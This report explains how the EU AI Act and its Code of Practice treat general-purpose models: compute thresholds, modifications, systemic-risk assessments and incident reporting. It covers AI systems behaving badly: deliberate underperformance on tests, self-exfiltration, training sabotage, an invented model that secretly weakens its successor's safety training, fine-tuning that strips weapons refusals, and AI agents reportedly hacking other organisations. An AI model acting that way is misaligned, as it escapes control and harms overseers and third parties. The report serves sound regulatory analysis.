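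A better rule would require developers to enforce the exclusions they set. The developer of the office agent could block it from scoring applicants, or make it ask a person first, for all customers at once. The European Parliament and Council already took this approach in the new ban on sexual imagery, which can cover a system that lacks adequate safeguards even if its provider states a harmless purpose. The Commission could recommend similar safeguards in its guidelines on Article 25, but a binding test of this kind for high-risk uses would probably require another amendment to the Act.

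## What must developers of general-purpose models do as their models change?

The developer of the language model inside the hiring tool has to keep certain documents up to date as the model changes, but it does not have to pass a conformity assessment. Its duties already apply. Who changes a general-purpose model matters more than whether the change makes it new, which is the main legal issue for high-risk systems. A developer can retrain its own model many times without legally creating a new one, but another company that retrains it heavily enough becomes a provider itself.

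### What every model provider must do

Article 53, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, keep it up to date, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
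- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' objections to the use of their works;
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Until official standards exist, developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Those that don't follow it must show compliance in another way.

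The information for companies that build on the model matters most to the maker of the hiring tool. If retraining makes the model worse at reading French CVs, the developer should revise its description of the model's limits. But Article 53 sets no deadline for this revision and does not expressly require the developer to alert its customers.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write either set of documents or appoint a representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters, architecture and information on how to use it, and let anyone use, modify and share the model. The European Commission reads these conditions strictly in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A research-only licence does not qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to ask for separate permission. Proportionate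 safety restrictions are acceptable.

The exemption for open models does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary, because published parameters reveal little about the data behind them. It also ends if the model has systemic risk. A company that wants to modify a smaller open model may find that the original developer never wrote documentation to build on.

### Which models count as general-purpose

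The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is hard to apply without testing every model, so the Commission uses an indicative threshold. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in training) and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate amount:

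*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. One of the Commission's example models has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so even quite small language models can pass the threshold.

A model's capabilities still take priority over its training compute. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model below the compute threshold can qualify in exceptional cases. The indicative test can fail for *ESM3*, a protein model that performs many tasks within biology but does not generate language. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that the Commission either designate the model under a broad reading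 of the definition or revise the guidelines. The Commission could revise the guidelines on its own, since they are not binding.

### One model from pre-training onwards

Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it its general abilities. The life cycle includes everything the developer later does to the model, before and after release. A developer that fine-tunes a model, shrinks it and then teaches it to use a web browser therefore still has one model in law, and must keep that model's documentation up to date throughout the life cycle.

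The final guidelines confirm that the compute test for creating a new model applies only to companies other than the original developer, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains in a comparison with the draft. This spares the original developer the disputes about substantial modification that makers of high-risk systems face. It also means that the developer's own small updates can never add up to a new model, however different the result. For an ordinary model, the developer only has to describe the changed model accurately. Developers of models with systemic risk must also keep assessing and reducing the risks as the model changes.

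A model that updates its own parameters on its developer's servers stays within the same life cycle. A successor usually starts a new one because it has its own pre-training run, and this should hold even if the older model wrote the successor's training code and much of its data.

### When a model is presumed to have systemic risk

Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

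The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. A company that plans to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission before the model exists. Its estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%.

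The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't base this argument on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways to manage a risk that remains. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

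A model can also cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold after release. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^24 on updates, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. The Commission tells developers to track the total throughout the model's life. A developer could argue that learning after release does not count, because Recital 111 describes the total as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment", but following the Commission is safer.

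If a model writes private training data for its successor, the developer must count the computation used to write that data, including discarded drafts, toward the successor's training total. The developer does not have to count the original training of the model that wrote the data, or tests that only measure performance.

The guidelines also exclude from the total any experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That exclusion no longer fits when an AI agent runs the experiments, draws the lessons and changes the training code. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, so the agent's work might have to be included. The guidelines, written in July 2025, do not address this case, and a developer that delegates much of its research to AI could reach quite different totals depending on whether that work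 counts.

### When another company becomes the provider

A *downstream modifier*, a company other than the original provider that alters a model, becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

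It chose a relative test because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more computation. A fixed limit would therefore cover modifications of large models that used very little new data.

The modifier may not know the original figure. If it cannot estimate it either, a fallback value applies:

- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

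A new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need only cover its modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. These rules are written for providers that release the modified model; whether the rules also cover a model used only internally is a separate question.

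### An invented example: a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the language model inside the hiring tool has 500 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Another company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP modifying the model to become a provider under the one-third test, which would take over 3.3 trillion tokens if it updated all the parameters.

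The software company wants to fine-tune the model on a million past job applications of about 1,000 tokens each. Training on these one billion tokens would take 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or one ten-thousandth of the compute used for the original training. If the company repeated the fine-tuning every night, it would need more than nine years to reach a third of the original compute, and the guidelines do not say whether compute from separate runs should be added together.

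The table compares this with other changes, all made by a company other than the original developer.

| Change | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original | Does the company become a model provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a million job applications | 3 × 10^21 | 0.01% | No |
| Further training on 2 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^24 | 20% | No, unless it has to use the fallback value |
| Further training on 4 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes, with the duties for systemic risk |
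| Distillation into a new, smaller model | 5.6 × 10^24 | 19% | Probably, as provider of the new model |
| Added memory | 0 | 0% | No |
| Added tools, with training on 5 billion tokens of examples | 1.5 × 10^22 | 0.05% | No |

A company that does the training on 2 trillion tokens can become a provider only because it can't find out how much compute the original model used. The training exceeds the fallback value of 3.3 × 10^24 but is well below the limit of 10^25 that would apply if the company knew the original figure. The original developer could prevent this by telling its customers how much compute it used.

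In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces examples from which a smaller "student" learns. If the student has 20 billion parameters and learns from 5 trillion tokens of text written by the teacher, training it takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Writing the text takes about 5 × 10^24, given that producing a token requires roughly a third as much computation per parameter as training on it. The student passes the 10^23 threshold on its training alone but stays below 10^25, even though it may have inherited much of the teacher's ability. If the company made the text publicly accessible, it would not have to count the computation used to write it, and the total would fall by almost 90%.

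A student with its own parameters and its own large training run is better seen as a new model than as a modified version of the teacher. If it were a modified version, 19% would be too little to make the company a provider. Treating the student as new is less convincing when a company distils into a model that someone else has already trained, since this is closer to ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller model.

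Developers can give a model stored memory and extra software tools without further training. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues advised the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, on how to recognise a new model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), they take the view that adding memory or tools does not modify a model, although training it to use the tools does. Either addition can still change the *system* around the model. If that system is high-risk, its provider must deal with the change under the rules on substantial modification. For a general assistant, Schnurr points out, there is usually no initial assessment to compare the change with.

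It can also be hard to tell who made a modification. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over the parameters. The Commission says control of the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who made the change. On that basis, the developer is probably responsible for a model that retrains itself on the developer's servers, and the customer for a copy that retrains itself on the customer's computers.

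### Can a small amount of compute make a large difference?

One objection to the one-third test is that a model can change a great deal with little training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, reports that training after the main run can greatly improve particular skills with a modest amount of compute. It cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage, mainly to improve reasoning. If the other 80% went into the base model, the later stage used a quarter as much compute as the base model. Another company that used the same amount to turn that base model into a reasoning model would have stayed below the one-third limit.

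Self-modifying systems can also improve without any further training compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent described earlier, improved by rewriting its own software while its language model's parameters stayed fixed. Erben and colleagues add that some models reason better when they use more computation to answer each question, which a count of training compute also misses.

The test is an even weaker measure of danger. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them, and that a model's tendencies, and so its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. For example, a company might train a model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons. The modified model would score the same on ordinary capability tests, and the extra training could take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original.

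The Commission could point to its guidelines, under which one-third is only an indicator and a significant change in systemic risk is enough. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they pass the one-third mark. A company below it could reasonably expect the Commission to leave it alone.

Some legal duties still apply when a modification is small. If the fine-tuned model goes into a hiring tool, the tool's provider must meet the high-risk rules from December 2027, however little compute the fine-tuning used. The Commission shifts responsibility for large modifications to whoever makes them because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk, which implies that the developer should anticipate smaller ones. This works if the developer controls access to the model, but once it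 has published the parameters, it can no longer stop misuse, even misuse it anticipated.

The gap therefore mainly concerns companies that cheaply modify powerful open models and release them for general use. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces part of the problem to the Act's failure to define "AI model" clearly, which leaves doubt about whether some modified models are regulated at all.

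### Why the Commission uses a simple number

A company can estimate training compute before it has a model to test. Compute reflects both model size and quantity of data, and it tends to rise with cost, so basing duties on it places the heaviest ones on companies that can afford them. Outsiders may be able to check it from hardware records without seeing trade secrets. Many European businesses modify existing models, and a Commission spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that small modifications should not bring an undue burden.

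These are good reasons for using compute to decide who must write documentation. A company that has used a third of the original compute has probably also used a lot of new data, so a copyright policy and a training summary make sense. These reasons are weaker for using compute to find dangerous modifications, because the amount of data is a poor indicator of harm. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and expects few modifications to reach the limit for now.

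### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues examined the alternative of testing both versions and measuring the difference. One way is to give each version a *capability profile*, a set of scores for broad abilities such as reasoning, and add up the sizes of the changes. Suppose a model scores 3.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 3.5 on four abilities, and a modified version scores 3.2, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.4. The distance between them is 0.2 + 0 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.3. If that exceeded a limit set by regulators, the modified version would count as a new model.

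The researchers prefer this sum to the largest single change (1.0 here) because successive changes in the same direction add up. Under the sum, a model that drifted a little every month would eventually pass the limit. The rules on small modifications of high-risk systems lack such a cumulative test.

A second method compares the two models' answers question by question. Its score, called CAPA, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

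κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models might each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly and give the same answer to 90% of them. Unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on about 65.3%, so the score is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. This method can reveal differences between models with equal accuracy, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions.

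Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for general-purpose models because those models are defined by their breadth. However, a profile of broad abilities could miss a narrow but dangerous improvement, such as better advice on making a pathogen. They suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies but leave the details to later work, and they leave policymakers to set the limit.

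Testing every modified model would burden small companies, so the researchers also looked for indicators that are easier to measure, including cost, compute, quantity of data and the size of the change to the parameters. They concluded that only experiments can show which of these predict a change in behaviour. Regulators would modify a range of models by a common method, vary the amount of modification, and measure how much each model's profile changed. Compute would not work as an indicator for some methods, such as storing parameters with fewer digits, which can alter behaviour while requiring almost no computation.

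They knew of no technique that could guarantee how far fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. This makes it harder to approve a self-modifying model's future changes in advance, but a developer can still test each new version before using it.

The most practical rule would probably combine the two approaches. The amount of compute used could still determine who writes documentation, while anyone who releases a modified version of a systemic-risk model would also run a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities and weakened safeguards. These behavioural tests would work equally well whether an engineer or the model itself had made the change.

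### Will the thresholds change?

Several parties have pushed to raise the 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, with a review twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. They acknowledged a case for lowering the threshold, since better training methods achieve the same capabilities with less compute every year.

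The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Digital Omnibus left the figure at 10^25. If it were raised to 10^26, the presumption would no longer apply to the model in the invented example. The fallback value for modifiers of systemic-risk models would also rise tenfold, because the guidelines tie it to the threshold.

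Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying the most advanced models by their results on a varied set of existing tests. This would measure capability more directly, but it could not be done until there was a model to test.

The guidelines also appear unchanged. In May 2026 the European Commission's page for them offered only the version of 18 July 2025, and no revised version had been found by early December. A legal update by Mayer Brown (2026) dates them 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake.

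### Models released before August 2025

Article 111(3) gives providers of models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of newer models have had to comply from the start, and the Commission has been able to enforce their duties since August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after those enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

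Under the life-cycle rule, the European Commission applies the later deadline to an older model throughout its life. A developer that released a model in July 2025 can therefore keep improving it and still have until August 2027 to comply, while a competitor that started pre-training in August 2025 and released a similar model in 2026 had to comply at once. This gives developers some reason to keep building on an old pre-training run, although the benefits of a better new model will usually matter more.

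By the deadline, the developer must have the required documents ready, but it need not retrain the model or make it "unlearn" data where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. If the developer no longer knows what some of the training data was, it must disclose and justify the gap in its copyright policy and training summary. The exemption for older models ends on a fixed date whether or not the model changes, unlike the exemption for older high-risk systems.

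## What must the most capable models' developers do about self-improvement and loss of control?

The developer in the invented example used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train its language model, so the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk. Besides documenting the model, the developer must meet four duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
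- assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, releasing or using it;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- protect the model, and the hardware that holds it, against attack and theft.

These duties already apply, though older models have extra time, and few other countries have anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies only two binding evaluation duties that apply to the company that built the model, one in Article 55 and the other in a South Korean law of 2025.

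The AI Act mentions self-improvement in Recital 110, on systemic risk, but not in Article 55. The recital includes risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". It therefore covers a routine practice at AI laboratories, which now use their models to help train the next ones.

The article does not specify methods. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

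### How the Code treats loss of control

Every company that follows the chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, self-replication, self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

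The Code's requirements are weaker for automated AI research than for loss of control. The Code lists automated research, alongside self-improvement, among the capabilities that can contribute to a systemic risk. Companies must take that list into account, but they do not have to set a limit on automated research. They must set limits for loss of control, but they could base those on something else, such as how well a model evades monitoring. A developer whose models had doubled the pace of its research might therefore cross none of its own limits. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, described earlier, goes further than the Code requires.

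The AI Office should at least learn about automated research, because each company must report how it uses a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The company must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and estimate when its models will pass the highest risk level they have reached so far.

The security rules treat a model as a possible *insider threat*, like a disgruntled employee. Companies must guard against a model copying its own parameters to another computer (*self-exfiltration*) or sabotaging training. The Code's standard measures are to run models in isolated environments and check training data for tampering. A model less capable than one anybody can download is exempt from the security rules.

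### From framework to report

A company first writes a *framework*, a document that explains how it will test its models, which results would make a risk unacceptable and which protections it would then need. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

For each model, the company then identifies the risks, writes scenarios of how harm could occur, runs tests, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it good tools and plenty of computing power, and minimise the chance that it deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company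 cannot find qualified ones after a proper search or the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For loss of control, it must have defined measurable *risk tiers* based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model and protections can fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed until it has added protections and repeated the assessment.

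By the day of release, the company must normally give the AI Office a *Model Report* with its reasons for releasing the model, the test results and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The company does not need the office's approval to release the model. After release, it monitors the model and gives outside researchers free access to study it.

### Which changes require a new assessment?

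How the law treats a change to a high-risk system depends on whether the change was foreseen. Under the Code, a company must repeat the full assessment and update its report if a change materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, though it can reuse the parts that still hold.

| Event | What the company must do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches a checkpoint set in the framework, such as an amount of extra training | Lighter tests, which can be automated | At the checkpoint |
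| The company trains the model further, adds tools or lets it compute for longer, and its abilities change materially | Full assessment and updated report | Before releasing the change |
| Customers start using the model in materially different ways | Full assessment and updated report, if the old reasoning no longer holds | Within a reasonable time |
| A serious incident or near miss occurs, or new research casts doubt on the earlier tests | Full assessment and updated report, if the old reasoning no longer holds | Within a reasonable time |
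| Six months pass, for one of the company's most capable models | Full assessment and updated report | At least every six months |

The six-month rule has exceptions, for example when the model has not changed or when the company will release a more capable one within a month.

Gradual change is less of a problem here than under the high-risk rules. Ten small updates can together undermine the company's reasoning even if none would alone, and the six-month review should catch changes the company missed.

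The duty to finish the assessment before release covers only "a deliberate change", so it is harder to apply to changes that a model makes to itself. Suppose a model learns from its users every night and slowly becomes good at breaking into computers. The better reading is that its developer remains responsible for each update, since the developer deliberately set up the learning. The Code supports this reading, because signatories agree to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The developer could still argue that nobody chose this result, so it has a "reasonable amount of time" after noticing to complete the assessment. Under the stricter reading, it would in practice have to collect the updates, test them together and release them in batches, because no company can complete a four-week assessment every night.

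### An invented example: a model that learns to do AI research

All the figures here are invented. The developer's framework includes a tier for loss of control. A model reaches this tier when it can complete half of 200 AI research tasks without help, such as finding the fault in a failed training run or designing an experiment. As a safety margin, the developer treats the tier as reached at 45%. At release, the model completes 22% of the tasks.

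Two months later, the company trains the model further on programming and research.

1. **Light check.** The framework requires an automated test after every 5 × 10^23 FLOP of extra training. At the second test, the model completes 38% of the tasks.
2. **Decision to reassess.** The company's report had said that its reasoning would no longer hold above 35%. The company must therefore complete a full assessment before it releases the new version. If the score had been 23%, it could probably have released the update without one.
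3. **New scenarios.** The company's engineers plan to let the model edit training code. The risk team adds a scenario in which the model weakens the safety training of its successor and hides the change.
4. **Full evaluation.** Internal and outside testers spend four weeks on the model. With better tools and more time per task, it completes 47%.
5. **Acceptance decision.** Because 47% is above 45%, the company has to add the protections that its framework lists for this tier. It isolates the model and has a person approve every change to training code. Testers then try 60 times to get a harmful change past the reviewers, and fail each time. The company repeats the assessment and accepts the risk.
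6. **Report.** The company completes the updated report, with a list of what changed and why, and releases the new version. It has five business days from finalising the report to send it to the AI Office. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.
7. **Monitoring.** Months later, a customer connects the model to new software that makes it much better at research. The company did not make this change, so it has a reasonable time to reassess the model.

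Such decisions are also uncertain. With only 200 tasks, a score of 44% is consistent with a true success rate between about 37% and 51%. The five-point margin is smaller than the sampling error, so the model would pass the company's limit even though its real ability might be above the tier. Similarly, 60 failed attempts to fool the reviewers cannot rule out a success rate of up to about 5%, which would be worrying if the model proposed hundreds of changes a week.

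The AI Office may also receive the report after customers have the new version. It can still intervene, but a company that has published the model's parameters cannot take them back.

### How soon must companies report incidents?

The Code's time limits for the first report largely match those for high-risk systems: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The Code adds a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration.

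The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also record relevant information before an incident occurs and keep it for at least five years.

The legal basis of the five-day limit is uncertain. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, a "serious incident" must lead to one of the harms covered by the other three limits. A model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing might not meet that definition. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so even a signatory could argue that it had nothing to report. Relying on that argument would be unwise. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office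 is already looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies.

### Who is responsible inside the company?

The duties in Article 55 fall on the company. Commitment 8 of the Code requires the company to divide four responsibilities among its managers, staff and auditors. The Code presumes that the arrangement in the table is sufficient if it suits the risks. The table also applies this arrangement to the invented example.

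| Responsibility | Who holds it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another independent body | Questions whether the new protections are good enough |
| Ownership | Executives in charge of research or products | Manage the risks of the extra training and the response to any incident |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Has the risk assessment carried out and monitors the protections |
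| Assurance | For example, the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate | Tells the board whether the company's risk process is adequate |

The most useful part of this arrangement is that different executives hold the roles in the second and third rows. A head of research who wants the new model for next month's experiments has a reason to find the risk acceptable, so someone else should run the checks. The separation would be less useful if both executives relied on the same AI model for their analysis. The Code does not forbid this, but the company would have to describe the model's role in its report.

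Companies have apparently found the division of responsibilities difficult to interpret. On 28 October 2026 the EU published the European Commission's study of Commitment 8, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. The study analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist.

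Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy *risk culture*. Signs of this culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against employees who report risks to the authorities. Employees can also report possible violations confidentially through the AI Office's whistleblower tool (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

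### Who has signed, and what does signing change?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

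Article 55 binds all of them if they release a model with systemic risk in the EU. According to the European Commission, the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signing mainly changes how a company proves it complies. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code. Other companies have to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models, and for access so the AI Office can run its own tests (European Commission).

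The benefits of signing the Code have limits. Under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect smaller fines, but one that ignored the Code would have little claim to leniency. Companies can withdraw their signatures at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and companies will have to decide whether to sign each new version.

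### Should companies set their own limits?

In the invented example, the company chose the research tasks, the 50% tier, the safety margin and the protections. It could have set the tier at 70% and released the model without any of those protections, if it could justify the choice to the AI Office. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, observes that the final version has less detail than earlier drafts on what frameworks should contain and relies more on general principles.

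In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that companies justify their conduct against criteria they set themselves, and that their value judgements can pass for technical methods. When OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that declines a task might still be able to do it. This was cautious, but it still involved choosing which error to risk. OpenAI also released Astra after finding that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests alone could not settle whether that was acceptable.

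The usual reply is that regulators could not set good limits either. Nobody knows what score on a set of research tasks would show that a model is dangerous, and a limit written into law might be obsolete within months. Martino Lena largely accepts this and proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers make such judgements. Every company would have to explain its decision at each point, which would make the companies easier to compare.

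The reply is convincing about the numbers, but it does not justify letting companies change them after seeing the results. A provider of a high-risk system must set its thresholds before testing. Under the Code, a company need not finalise its framework until two weeks before release, when it may already know most of the scores. It can later raise a tier if it records and explains the change. The AI Office could close much of this gap by expecting companies to fix their tiers before the full evaluation, and to report the result against the old tier whenever they introduce a new one.

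### How well do companies comply?

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have scored companies on each measure in the Code. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which used 65 criteria to grade the safety frameworks that twelve developers published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

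In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of all material changes, the company's account did not clearly identify what had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if a mention of the general subject is enough. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the stricter count, their accounts did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

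A language model did the first round of coding, and the reliability checks also relied on models, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The study also measures what companies disclosed, not whether they followed their frameworks. Still, it shows a weakness in the Code, which requires a company to describe how and why it updated its framework but does not expressly require it to list every changed commitment. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its main safety policy. In the one such revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings showed all five material changes. For a separate compliance framework, however, Anthropic published a list of changes but withdrew the three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the list.

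The AI Office is better placed to compare the texts, because signatories must send it every version unredacted. It has also begun to ask what companies do in practice. Mätzler reports that its first formal requests for information included additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act's confidentiality rules protect the answers, so the public may learn little about them unless the AI Office takes action against a company.

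## Does the Act cover models in testing or used only inside the company?

Most duties under the Act depend on a release. A general-purpose model counts as released when its developer first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Developers use their models well before then. Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Some models are never released. Whether the Act applies to such models became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems.

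### Two exemptions for research

Article 2, which has applied since February 2025, contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development. A university that trains a model to study how proteins fold, and uses it for nothing else, can rely on this exemption indefinitely. The exemption would not cover a company's general-purpose model that also drafts contracts and answers customers, even if the company's scientists use it too.

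Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before its release. The software company can therefore train its hiring tool and try it on old applications without meeting the Act's requirements. The exemption lifts only the AI Act's duties, so data protection law still governs what the company does with the CVs, and computer crime law still applies if a test goes wrong.

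The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr explains that Article 3(57) defines this as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the rules. A supermarket would be doing real-world testing if it let the unfinished hiring tool rank real job applicants. The limit makes sense because an applicant who misses an interview loses just as much when the faulty tool is a prototype.

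Providers of high-risk systems can still run such tests under Article 60. They must write a testing plan, register the test, accept oversight by the market surveillance authority and get informed consent from the people involved, among other safeguards. A test that meets the conditions does not count as a release. Article 60 will matter for hiring tools only from December 2027. Applicants who want the job may not feel free to refuse consent, so the supermarket would probably have to offer them an ordinary review by a recruiter as an alternative.

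Schnurr finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk. A developer that wants to try a new chat model on the public cannot submit a plan and proceed under it, so the trial is either exempt or subject to the full set of duties. A provider that has declared its CV software not high-risk cannot use Article 60 either. If an authority later rejects the declaration, the provider's trials may turn out to have needed a plan and consent.

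The definition of real-world testing also mentions only systems, so it is unclear whether the limit on Article 2(8) applies to models at all. In practice, the public can use a model only through a system, such as a chat window, and a regulator could apply the limit to that system.

### When does an outside test become a release?

Schnurr describes three common ways of testing new models on outsiders, and the Act does not clearly classify any of them.

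Before a commercial launch, developers often put new models on public comparison sites such as LMArena, where visitors try different models and judge their answers. This can be a release even if the model is free and the developer says it is only collecting feedback, because anyone in the EU can use it. A week-long trial that limits each visitor's use looks like a test, but that description is much less convincing if the model stays on the site for months and people come back to it for their work.

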